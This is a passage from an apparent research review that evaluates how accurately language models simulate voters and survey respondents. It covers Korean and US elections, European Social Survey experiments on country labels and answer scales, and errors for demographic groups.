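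Kang searched the short justifications that the models wrote for each vote. EXAONE and Qwen3 both gave Ahn 0.9% of the vote, but EXAONE's justifications mentioned him in only 0.7% of cases, and 97% of the personas whose justifications mentioned him voted for him. Qwen3's mentioned him in 10.6% of cases, and only 7% of those personas voted for him.

Kang then rewrote the 2017 prompt for Qwen3, using only information that was public before election day. The new version listed Ahn first, described his promises as fully as those of the two main candidates, and presented the election as a three-way race. Ahn's share rose from 0.9% to 18.8%, and the overall error fell from 13.3 to 5.1 points. Kang concludes that the wording of the prompt mattered more than any gap in the model's knowledge.

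However, Kang already knew which candidate the simulation had underestimated when he chose whom to emphasise. Giving the same prominence to Yoo Seung-min, who won 6.8%, would show whether the prompt had corrected an error or just promoted whoever it put first. If Yoo also jumped to 19%, the accurate figure for Ahn would be luck. With the rewritten prompt, Yoo's share fell from 0.5% to zero, so the change did not help every smaller candidate.

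The 2025 election suggests a real risk that models will overestimate a third candidate's support. Lee Jun-seok won 8.3% of the vote, but when Kang added him to the simulation, Llama gave him 13.8%, EXAONE 25.0% and the DeepSeek model 31.8%. Kang treats this as the same problem as Ahn's disappearance from the simulated results, although the models underestimated Ahn's support and overestimated Lee's. They evidently could not reliably distinguish a third candidate with a fifth of the vote from one with a twelfth.

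These results are among the better evidence that the number of serious candidates affects accuracy independently of language. Qwen3 was far less accurate in the five-candidate race of 2017 than in the nearly two-way race of 2022, even though the country, language and method were the same. Averaging the error over more candidates should, if anything, have made 2017 look better. But Kang's method was built around two camps, with a moderate group told to choose between them, so some of the difficulty with a centrist candidate comes from the personas rather than the model.

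### Models that err in opposite directions

In a simulation of South Korea's 2025 presidential election as a two-way race, Qwen3 gave the progressive Lee Jae-myung 61.3% of the vote, about 12 points too many. EXAONE gave the conservative Kim Moon-soo 58.4%, about 17 points too many. Both models had the same personas and Korean prompts, so neither the language nor the party system can explain why they erred in opposite directions. EXAONE was trained on a larger share of Korean text but was not clearly more accurate. Over five elections, its average error was 7.8 points, compared with 6.5 for Qwen3, though it predicted one more winner correctly.

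Kang points out that averaging the two models would put Lee within 2.1 points of his real share. The average would still overstate Kim's share by more than 7 points, since the simulation had no third candidate to take votes from him.

He also tried to correct the errors by reweighting the personas, so that some count for more than others. The weight of persona $i$ is

$$w_i\propto\exp\left(\beta_{m,o}+\beta_{o,s}\right)$$

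where $m$ is the model, $o$ the persona's political orientation and $s$ its province. The first term corrects for a model that gets conservatives wrong everywhere, for example, and the second for one that gets them wrong in a particular province. Kang chose the $\beta$ values that best reproduced four elections, then applied them to the fifth, and repeated this for each election in turn.

Reweighting lowered the average error from 6.1 points, for a plain average of the four models, to 5.8, but it gave the correct winner in three out of five elections instead of four. For 2017 it made no real difference (11.8 points against 11.7). Reweighting can raise Ahn's share only by giving more influence to personas who already voted for him, and there were very few of them.

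The error fell from 2.29 to 1.57 points on the 2022 local elections, which Kang had kept out of the fitting. Both methods still predicted the wrong national winner, and EXAONE on its own had an error of only 0.54. Kang also checked the 2020 election, where reweighting had helped most, by shuffling the results of the other elections 100 times so that the method was fitted to wrong outcomes. The error with the true results was close to the middle of the errors with the shuffled ones. This makes it doubtful that the method had learned much about how the models go wrong, and five elections are very few to learn from.

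### The American midterms of November 2026

If simulation works best for English-speaking voters in a two-party system, American elections should be the easiest test. Two research groups published simulations of the 2026 midterms, in which the Democrats won the popular vote for the House and a majority in the Senate.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive Senate races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it finalized its simulated forecasts five weeks before the election, so the results could not have influenced them. Its researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed model of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and current party identification. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each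 candidate.

| | Simulation | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners named correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The first row gives the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties. This is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more than small ones. If a simulation gives one party 4 points too many and the other 4 too few, the margin is off by 8, so an error of 8.3 points in the margin corresponds to about 4.2 points in each party's share. That is much smaller than the errors in the European study, but American states are easier to forecast from their previous results.

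Much of the simulation's error came from a lean towards Republicans, which the polls shared. After removing each method's average lean, the error was about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. A gap of about one point over 14 races, and one more winner correctly predicted by the polls, is not conclusive evidence that polls are better. Still, a recent model did not beat ordinary polling averages, even under the conditions thought to suit it best and with a good deal of human data built into its personas. Verasight based its comparison on preliminary returns from 5 November.

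Polls can also pick up changes closer to the election. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five polling organisations' final polls in up to six close Senate races. On average, the New York Times and Siena missed the margin by 2.1 points and Emerson by 7.15. These figures are not directly comparable with Verasight's, because they are plain averages for fewer races and later polls, but they show how much real polls vary in accuracy. *AI polls are fake polls* argues that polls and silicon samples differ in principle, because a poll gathers new information from people while a silicon sample only processes existing information. On this view, a simulation can reflect a change in opinion only if someone adds news of the change to the prompt or to the data behind the personas.

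In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated the vote for the U.S. House of Representatives before the election. They gave each simulated voter an invented life story, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then followed the steps that psychologists think people take when they answer a survey question. The researchers combined the answers with population data to estimate the national result. Their estimate was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average, and they interpreted the difference as a sign that the model still leaned to the left.

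The simulation did better against the election result than that comparison had suggested. In mid-November, with votes still being counted, Morris (2026), who also co-wrote the Verasight report, expected the Democrats to win the national House vote by about 14 points (*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). On that figure, the simulation overstated the Democratic margin by nearly 5 points, and the polling average understated it by about 5. One national result cannot show that the method is as good as polling, particularly since Jonaitis and colleagues describe considerable uncertainty in their estimates.

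The two simulations leaned in opposite directions, despite covering the same month, country and language. Verasight may have underestimated how far voters had moved towards the Democrats since 2024 because it tied its personas to that year's election, which Donald Trump won. By contrast, Jonaitis and colleagues' enriched personas were more Democratic than ones with demographic facts alone, and those exposed to news gave the Democrats a larger lead than those without it, though the researchers could not separate the effects of all the additions.

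## Experiments that change the prompt: country name, answer format, number of parties and party identification

Countries differ in language, parties and much else, so a gap in a model's accuracy between two countries could have many causes. Researchers can narrow these down by changing one part of the prompt while keeping the model, respondents and questions the same.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, did this with the European Social Survey (ESS), which put the same questions to people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Wang randomly drew 685 respondents from each country, matching the size of the smallest national sample. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), then answered 42 questions as each respondent. All the prompts were in English, although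 tests on values and on European elections have shown that translation can change the results. Qwen was more accurate, and the figures below are for Qwen unless stated otherwise.

### What the country label adds

For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers by country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. A negative correlation means the model tends to rank the countries backwards. The table gives the median over the 42 questions.

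| Contents of the persona | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country | 0.52 |
| Country alone | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts, including education, income and left-right position | 0.44 |
| All except region | 0.42 |
| All except region and country | 0.34 |

Adding the country label to a minimal persona produced almost all of the improvement. Nothing Wang added after that gave a consistent gain, and adding political or socioeconomic facts to the minimal persona made the country averages slightly less accurate. Small differences in the table mean little, because two identical runs differed by a median of 0.06 per question.

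The full persona still reached 0.34 without the country and region, partly because other facts in it indicate the country. Wang trained a simple text classifier on these personas, and it identified the right country 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing. The most useful clues were phrases describing education, marital status and main activity.

Wang also gave every respondent the wrong country without changing the rest of the persona. On questions with ordinary scales, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right label, 0.40 with no label and 0.34 with a wrong one. The model therefore responds to the particular country named.

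But the simulated averages of respondents given the wrong label matched those of the named country about as poorly as those of their own. If the label alone determined the averages, French respondents labelled as Poles should have had averages close to those of real Poles. This result is hard to reconcile with Wang's conclusion that personal details do not revise what the model assumes about a country. In a full persona, personal details that do not fit the label evidently weaken its effect.

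Qu and Wang had tried something similar with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They told it that American respondents lived in Japan and compared its answers with the respondents' real votes. Agreement was low on all three of their measures. This shows little more than that the country label matters, since a person in Japan would have no reason to vote for an American party.

### Scales that the model reads backwards

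For 39 of the 42 questions, Wang's prompts gave the answer scale only as numbers, such as "Scale: 1-5", whereas ESS respondents see a card that explains what the numbers mean. For example, on the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. A model that treats 5 as strong agreement will rank the most tolerant countries as the least tolerant. The correlation on this question was −0.82.

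Eleven questions had negative correlations, and ten of them were among the 13 whose numbers run against the wording in this way. Adding the country label usually made the ranking worse on these 13, as expected if the model represented each country roughly correctly but answered on a reversed scale.

An earlier version of the personas, which mistakenly included the answers to seven of the questions, supports this explanation. One of those answers was how often the person attended religious services. When the model was asked that question, its answers had a correlation of −0.37 with the real ones. A shortage of training text about a country could not cause that error, because the answer was in the prompt.

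Wang tested the explanation directly by running 22 of the questions with and without the country label, and with and without words describing the two ends of the scale. With the country label, the median correlation was about 0.32 when the scale had only numbers and 0.65 when its ends were described. Once the ends were described, adding the country label improved the results for 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison and for all of the others. Llama showed the same pattern.

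Labelling the scale thus mattered about as much as naming the country. With labelled scales, adding the country's name to personas that left out the region raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.64. Wang notes that published studies present their scales differently, so some of their disagreements may come from the format.

The format also weakens two of Wang's other findings. First, the model does well on trust in the police and parliament but badly on health, income and safety after dark. The simpler explanation is that the health, income and safety questions with negative correlations all have reversed scales, though it may also be that people write more about a country's institutions than about residents' private lives. Second, adding a person's income to the prompt made the model's answers about living comfortably on that income worse. On that question 1 is the most comfortable answer,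 so a model that correctly links higher income with more comfort, but treats 4 as the best score, will be less accurate when given the income. Wang tested the more detailed personas on scales without labels, and they might do better with labels.

### Why the averages can be right when the individuals are wrong

Within countries, the simulated answers were almost uncorrelated with the real ones. Wang calculated the correlation for each question across each country's respondents, and the median was at most 0.028 for every combination of model and prompt. A regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position reached 0.210. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers, but its score shows that the personas contained useful information that was mostly not reflected in the models' answers.

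Asking Qwen to predict how the described person would answer, rather than to answer as that person, made no difference. Describing the ends of the scales improved the result on the 22 questions, but only from 0.010 to 0.079. Wang repeated a run and found that 95% of the variation in answers within countries was random.

This explains how a silicon sample can rank countries moderately well while being almost useless for individuals. Suppose the model starts from one typical answer for Swedes and another for Greeks, then adds random noise to each person's answer. Over 685 people the noise nearly cancels, so each country's average is close to its typical answer. But simulated Swedes differ from one another only by the noise.

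Accurate averages therefore do not indicate where individual predictions will be accurate. Switzerland's averages were among the best matched, but its individual correlation was only 0.014. Israel had the highest individual correlation of any country, 0.077, although its averages matched less well. Across all 30 countries, the two kinds of accuracy had a weak negative correlation of −0.21.

Results from small models may overstate the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* used the same round of the ESS to simulate 14,000 people in 28 countries with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The prompts listed the answer options in words where the survey did, and the personas included 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about nature or tradition. The simulated answers to 15 questions correlated with the real people's answers at 0.28 and 0.26. These correlations reflect differences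 between countries as well as within them, so they are not directly comparable with Wang's. A regression on the same personas explained 19.2% of the variation in people's answers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44.

These larger models gave too little weight to the country. The country accounted for about 32% of the variation that the personas could predict in real people's answers, compared with 14% in Gemini's answers and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. Both models relied heavily on whichever personal value was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, how much the person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14% among real respondents.

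In a further experiment, removing the three facts that GPT-5-mini relied on most for each question eliminated about half of the variation that the persona had produced. So Wang's finding that extra detail adds little depends on which model receives it and how closely the detail relates to the question. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, reports that prompt changes that make simulated individuals more accurate can make the overall distribution of answers fit worse.

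### Neighbouring countries make a better estimate

Wang compared the simulation with a method that estimates a country's average answer from the real averages of the other countries in the same region, without using a language model.

| Method | Median correlation across countries | Typical error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with full personas | 0.44 | 18.0% |
| Average of the neighbours | 0.55 | 5.6% |
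| Region combined with GDP per person | 0.62 | 5.2% |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical error was 1.8 points for Qwen and about 0.6 for the neighbours. The neighbours were closer on 41 of the 42 questions, so reversed scales cannot be the main reason for Qwen's larger errors. The neighbours' advantage in ranking is less certain, because Qwen reached 0.52 when its persona contained only the country.

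Qwen also made countries too similar. Their simulated averages varied only 0.28 times as much as the real ones and were too high overall in every country. The neighbour method requires real survey data from nearby countries, but anyone checking a simulation across European countries already has such data. Wang thinks the model could be useful for exploratory rankings where no comparable country has a survey, on topics where it has done well in earlier checks.

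### Europe's best-simulated countries do not speak English

Wang used English prompts and, for each country in the ESS, correlated the simulated and real averages across all 42 questions. Finland had the highest correlation, at 0.91, with Switzerland's the same after rounding, and Bulgaria had the lowest, at 0.69. Neither the United Kingdom nor Ireland, the two ESS countries where most people speak English at home, scored higher than Finland. If English text were the main source of accuracy, both should have stood out.

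This test could easily miss a small advantage for English-speaking countries, because most of the scores fall in a narrow band and Wang warns that the measure does not distinguish well between countries. When Wang measured the size of the errors instead, the typical error ranged only from 16% to 22% of the scale, and several Western European countries moved into the less accurate group. Still, a large advantage is hard to reconcile with Finland's position at the top.

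Newer models show a similar geographic pattern when they answer without a persona. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 ESS questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, again in English. The default answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians. Adjusting for each country's mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics barely changed the differences. These results do not suggest a special advantage for English speakers in Europe, although default answers are a poor guide to how well a model simulates a country.

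Using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several older models, Geng, He and Trotta also found that simulations worked worse for Bulgarians than for people from other countries. In Wang's results, Qwen's averages were too high by 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. A shortage of Bulgarian text may not explain this gap, because Finnish has fewer speakers than Bulgarian. Qwen may instead be giving every country similar, fairly high scores for trust and satisfaction, which would make its errors largest where people are least trusting and satisfied.

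### Two answer options against four

Qi and colleagues base their claim about two-party systems on comparisons between countries. Qu and Wang came closer to isolating the effect of the number of choices by simulating the party preferences of Americans in the World Values Survey twice. One version had four options: Democrat, Republican, another party, and a combined option for no answer, don't know or would not vote. The other version kept only respondents who had chosen one of the two main parties and allowed only those two answers.

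| Version | Agreement score | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 65.9% | 0.306 | 51% |
| Four options | 29.2% | 0.109 | 21% |

The last column follows from the other two and the definition of kappa. It shows that much of the 37-point drop in agreement is arithmetic. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had kept its kappa of 0.306 with four options, its agreement score would still have fallen to about 45%. Chance thus accounts for about 21 points of the drop, and a real loss of accuracy for the other 16. (Taking the two changes in the opposite order gives 27 and 10.)

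Even the real loss is not clear evidence about party systems, because the two versions include different people. The two-option version leaves out everyone who was undecided, would not vote or preferred a small party. These people are hard to identify from a persona, however many parties compete. The two added options also don't turn the United States into a multi-party system, since one is a catch-all for small parties and the other is for people who named no party.

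A cleaner experiment would keep only the Democrats and Republicans but show the model either two or four options. If accuracy fell with four, the longer list would be the cause. The Korean simulations come close to this experiment with a real third candidate. Ahn Cheol-soo received almost no votes in Kang's first simulation of the 2017 election, but won nearly a fifth of the vote once the prompt gave him more prominence. So the way a prompt presents the options can matter as much as their number.

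### What ideology and party identification add

Qu and Wang also varied the persona while keeping the language, the country and the two-option question the same. When the persona included only demographic facts, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 54.7% of the party choices, with a kappa of 0.145. Adding the person's position on a left-right scale raised these figures to 65.9% and 0.306.

The personas still lacked party identification, which the survey did not provide. When Argyle and colleagues included both party and ideology, GPT-3 reached kappas of 0.69 to 0.77. The personas for Germans in 2017 did include party identification, and GPT-3.5's kappa for them was roughly 0.36. So, after correcting for chance, GPT-3.5 simulated Germans choosing among nine outcomes slightly better than it simulated these Americans choosing between two parties. The surveys and versions of GPT-3.5 differed, but the comparison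 shows that the contents of the persona can outweigh the supposed advantages of English and a two-party system.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Sen and colleagues varied many parts of a simulation of the 2024 American vote. They also found that including attitudes such as party identification and ideology had the strongest and most consistent effect on accuracy. This is compatible with Wang's finding that political facts do not help, because Wang's personas described party affiliation in general terms without naming a party, and Wang was estimating national averages on mostly non-electoral questions.

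Naming a person's party in the prompt helps most where people reliably vote for their party, because models treat party as close to decisive. The review *AI-generated survey data* cites a simulation by Sun and colleagues in which 99.96% of Democrats and 99.22% of Republicans voted for their own party's candidate. Real partisans are less loyal, but in a two-party system, predicting that people will vote for their own party is seldom wrong. It causes more errors in Germany, where many people identify with no party or vote for a party other than their own.

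Policy views are a poor substitute for party identification in Germany. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a language model recommended parties to German voters from their views on three issues. Its recommendation matched the actual vote of just over a third of them. It recommended the AfD to 29%, about twice the party's share in the sample, and the Left to under 2%. The model was asked to give advice rather than predict votes, so not all the mismatches are errors, but they show that several parties can suit the same opinions.

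### A worked breakdown of the two-party advantage

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement, of how much of the gap between American and German scores reflects the model and how much would appear with any method. It starts with GPT-3's agreement score for the 2016 American election, 0.87, and ends with GPT-3.5's score for the 2017 German election, 0.46.

| Step | Agreement score | Change |
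|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on American voters (kappa 0.73) | 0.87 | |
| The same kappa with German chance agreement | 0.77 | −0.10 |
| Copying each German's party, if everyone had one | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| A regression fitted to the real German votes | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 on German respondents | 0.46 | −0.16 |

The second row shows the score that would be equally impressive in Germany. Chance agreement there is about 0.16 if the simulated party totals are right, so a kappa of 0.73 corresponds to a score of 0.16 + 0.73 × 0.84, or 0.77.

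The third row concerns party identification. Predicting that people vote for the party they identify with would be correct for 55% of all the German respondents, which is 71% of the 78% who named a party. The row assumes that the other 22% would be equally loyal if they had a party, which is generous. The 6 points lost here come from Germans who identify with a party but don't vote or vote for another.

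If the regression's 0.62 is read as a match rate, it is the practical ceiling for personas of this kind. It is 9 points below the third row because some respondents have no party identification to copy, and the regression's other information only partly makes up for this. Chance agreement and the greater difficulty of predicting German votes together account for 25 of the 41 points, and would do so even if the model knew as much about Germany as about the United States.

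A shortage of German text could explain at most the last 16 points, and perhaps far fewer. GPT-3.5's votes were random draws, while GPT-3's were the more likely of two choices. Even a perfectly informed forecaster would match only about 43% of votes with random draws, compared with 55% for copying the stated party, so random drawing alone can lower the match rate by 12 points or more.

The breakdown depends on the order of the steps. Chance agreement accounts for 10 points if it comes first and 23 if it comes last. Kappa, which avoids this problem, falls from 0.73 for the Americans to about 0.55 for the German regression and 0.36 for GPT-3.5, so about half of the gap remains even with a method fitted to the real votes.

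The calculation also assumes that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are equally capable, ignores that the American study left out non-voters, and treats GPT-3's score as the American ceiling. A regression fitted to the American votes might do better. If it reached a kappa of 0.80, for example, GPT-3 would fall 0.07 short of the ceiling in the United States and GPT-3.5 would fall 0.19 short in Germany. Only 0.12 of the total gap of 0.37 would then be due to the models and how the researchers used them.

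## Errors among demographic groups within a country

Language models usually simulate Americans better than other populations, but a simulation that is accurate for the country as a whole can still have large errors for groups within it. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a simulation of American opinion that was off by 6.6 percentage points overall, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

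The model pulled every group towards an even split, so the errors for the two parties could largely cancel out. When Verasight increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

The company's first test, in 2025, had a similar result. Morris and Leff (2026) write in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that the test came within four points of the real figures on common political questions, but its errors for demographic groups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups. The original report, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), gives an error of 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump and 30 points for Pacific Islanders.

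Some of the error for Pacific Islanders may come from the human survey. They are well under 1% of Americans, so an ordinary national sample contains only a handful. Even with 25 of them, the survey's percentage would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Black Americans are a much larger group, so sampling error is a less convincing explanation for the 15-point error.

### Averages, variety and distance

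A simulation can misrepresent demographic groups in several ways, which need different remedies. In the invented example below, two groups of five people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Group A | Group B | Group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 and 6 |
| Wrong averages | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7 and 8 |
| Too little variety | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 and 6 |
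| Exaggerated distance | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 and 7 |

The simulation with wrong averages puts everyone two points too high but keeps the disagreements within each group and the one-point gap between the groups. The simulation with too little variety has the right averages, but everyone in a group gives the same answer. The simulation with exaggerated distance widens the gap between the groups from one point to three.

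These errors can hide each other. The variance of all the answers, which measures how widely they spread, is the sum of two parts:

$$\sigma^2=\sum_g w_g\sigma_g^2+\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\mu)^2$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance within the group, $\mu_g$ is its average and $\mu$ is the overall average. In the real answers, the variance within groups is 2 and the gap between the groups adds 0.25, for a total of 2.25. If a model answers 4 for everyone in group A and 7 for everyone in group B, the variance within groups falls to zero and the gap triples, but the overall average is still 5.5 and the total variance is still 2.25. Someone who checked only the national average and variance would miss both errors.

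### Education, income, race and party

Ratto (2026) made the broadest comparison of groups in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, giving three leading models personas and checking their answers against ten American and Canadian surveys. The questions covered seven topics, including health, crime, politics and values. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

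The models also did worse than the simple rule of giving every group the survey's overall average. That rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the real national result, which a silicon sample is supposed to replace. Still, a researcher who already had that result would have done better by assuming that all the groups were identical than by using the models to estimate their differences.

Qu and Wang tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on Americans' environmental priorities and likewise found higher kappas for university graduates and for the upper and middle classes. Kappas were also slightly higher for men than for women, and higher for white respondents and those in the "other" ethnic category than for the remaining ethnic groups. Even so, the kappa for Americans as a whole was modest.

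Kappa may be higher for graduates because their answers are easier to predict from the five environmental facts in the personas, rather than because the model has more information about graduates.

On 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins, which are simulated versions of particular real people. The twins were based on members of a standing panel of Americans that Pew surveys regularly. According to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), Pew gave a language model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had it complete new questionnaires as that person. In principle, this should work better than a short persona, because the earlier answers show how a person differs from others of the same age, race and education. Smith (2026), writing for the Pew team in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated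 public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

The finding about Black adults agrees with Ratto's result for minorities and with Verasight's 15-point error, but accuracy depends on the question. GPT-3 predicted Black respondents' 2012 votes very well because nearly all of them voted the same way. A model that treats Black Americans as a bloc will do much worse on questions that divide them.

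The finding about Republicans is less general. In Verasight's simulation the error was larger for Democrats, and in the abortion test described earlier, which party had the larger error depended on the model. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey and likewise found large differences between models. They also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis, which they note people often cite as a strength of synthetic respondents.

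### Why age gives contradictory results

When Qi and colleagues divided their simulated votes by age, GPT-3.5-Turbo was least accurate for people aged 18 to 30 in both the United States and Germany, and its agreement score rose with age. They also set out to compare well-represented and under-represented ethnic groups, but age is the only demographic difference among their main findings.

Since the pattern appears in both countries, neither English nor a two-party system is needed to produce it. A more likely cause is party identification. Young people have had less time to settle on a party, so the party in the persona is a weaker predictor of their vote. GPT-3.5 was also less accurate for German voters who felt close to no party or voted for a party other than the one they felt close to. If this explanation is right, a regression fitted to the real votes would also do worse on the young,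 and the errors would come from the personas as well as the model.

Qu and Wang also found notably higher kappas for older Americans, on a different kind of question. They attribute the other gaps to men, graduates and people with higher incomes being more visible in the text that models learn from. The age result is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because older people write less online than younger people. If accuracy depended on the amount of text, the model should have simulated older people worse.

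Santurkar and colleagues (2023), however, found that language models represent people over 65 poorly. Qu and Wang mention the conflict and suggest that it arose because the studies used different models. That may be part of the reason, but the studies also measured different things. Santurkar and colleagues examined the answers that models give both by default and when playing a persona, whereas Qu and Wang tested only personas and scored them person by person.

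An invented example shows how both results could be true of a single model. Suppose 68% of people under 30 and 45% of people over 65 support a policy, and the model's default answers show 70% support. Those answers are much closer to the views of the young. But if the model, given a description of each person, correctly predicts 80% of the older people's answers and 65% of the younger people's, it simulates the older group better. GPT-4o's results for Finland and Jordan showed the same kind of split.

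Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the most common answer within each demographic group in Singapore. Lam and colleagues report that the model was most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. It was much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. The higher accuracy for men and the ethnic majority resembles Qu and Wang's American results, but Qu and Wang found higher accuracy for older people than for the young.

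The difference in tasks may explain the reversal. A model can easily name a group's most common answer if the group largely agrees, and lifelong party loyalty doesn't help it predict answers to questions about values. The result for Christians, a minority in Singapore, also shows that a group need not be large for models to simulate it well. Many of them are English-speaking graduates, so the result could reflect a small effect of English within a single country, their education, or Christianity's prominence in Western text. The Singapore results can't distinguish between these explanations.

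On balance, the evidence suggests that young people's votes are harder to simulate than older people's. For other opinions, which age group is harder to simulate depends on the question and on what the score measures.

### Groups whose members all agree

Even where a group's average is right, its simulated members may be far too alike. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites two earlier studies. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated averages can look close to the real ones while the spread of answers and the relationships between variables are wrong. Their results also changed with the wording of the prompt and the date they ran it. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) found that simulated members of a demographic group differ less from one another than real members do.

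Newer models still understate how much people's answers vary. When Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate Singaporeans, the simulated answers varied less than the real ones on all 27 questions. Their standard deviation averaged 24% of the real figure when the researchers asked the questions in small batches, and 23% when they put all of them in one prompt. On eight questions, including those on theft, bribery and domestic violence, all of the more than 60,000 simulated people (30 for each of the 2,012 real respondents) gave the same answer.

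Homosexuality was the main exception. GPT-5.4's answers on it had 66% to 70% of the spread of real answers, and Lam and colleagues suggest that the model treats it as the one moral question on which Singaporeans are truly divided. Real Singaporeans also disagree about divorce and the death penalty, but the simulated answers on those topics had less than half of the real spread.

When simulated answers vary too little, a silicon sample looks much more precise than it is. The standard error of an average, which determines its margin of error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. If the simulated standard deviation is 24% of the real one, 1,000 simulated answers appear as precise as a survey of about 17,000 people (1,000 divided by 0.24²). A researcher could then mistake small differences for solid findings.

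Giving a model more information about each person does not necessarily restore the variety of opinion. Pew's digital twins drew on their panelists' earlier answers, yet Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that they made some opinions look nearly universal. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins and the people they simulated, across 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. It lists stereotyping and too little individuality among five systematic distortions.

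One likely reason language models exaggerate agreement within a demographic group is that they tend to give the most typical answer when asked for only one. A view held by a slim majority of the group then appears unanimous in the simulation.

### Do models exaggerate the differences between groups?

Pew's twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Wang and colleagues, at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, found nearly the opposite with a similar design. They gave eleven open models (7 to 72 billion parameters) eight of each respondent's earlier answers and 15 demographic facts. Their two American surveys were an older Pew survey on economic inequality (1,000 respondents, 63 questions to predict) and a survey on national identity and citizenship (1,513 respondents, 27 questions).

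They then compared pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points, excluding differences that could be due to chance. In the typical model, the simulated difference was only about a fifth of the real one. A regression given the same information and fitted to other respondents' real answers recovered 74% of the real difference in the Pew survey and 55% in the other survey. The respondents' records therefore contained enough information to predict much of the difference between groups.

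White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. On national identity, six models predicted that respondents of Mexican origin would care less about American ancestry than those of English origin, but they cared more.

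In the Pew survey, the typical model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Larger models reproduced more of the differences than smaller ones from the same family, by 6 to 18 points, but the best of all the models, including three commercial ones, still reproduced only about 60% of them.

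A further experiment shows that the simulated differences come from the demographic profile in the prompt. Wang and colleagues paired each respondent's earlier answers with the demographic profile of a randomly chosen respondent. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The typical difference in the simulated answers was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the prompt, but only 2 points when they grouped them by the respondents' true incomes.

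The model therefore based its answers mostly on the demographic label and very little on what the person had said. Researchers often check silicon samples by seeing whether they reproduce known differences between groups. This result undermines that check, because a model can pass it without representing any of the individuals. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that changing any demographic fact in a persona changed the models' answers, even where real people show no such difference.

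The way researchers combined the answers may partly explain why one set of digital twins exaggerated group differences while another shrank them. If a model gives every Democrat a 60% chance of supporting a policy and every Republican a 40% chance, the gap between the parties is 20 points when researchers average the probabilities, but 100 points when they count each person's more likely answer. The Taiwanese team averaged probabilities, while Pew had its twins fill in questionnaires. Scoring one model's output both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

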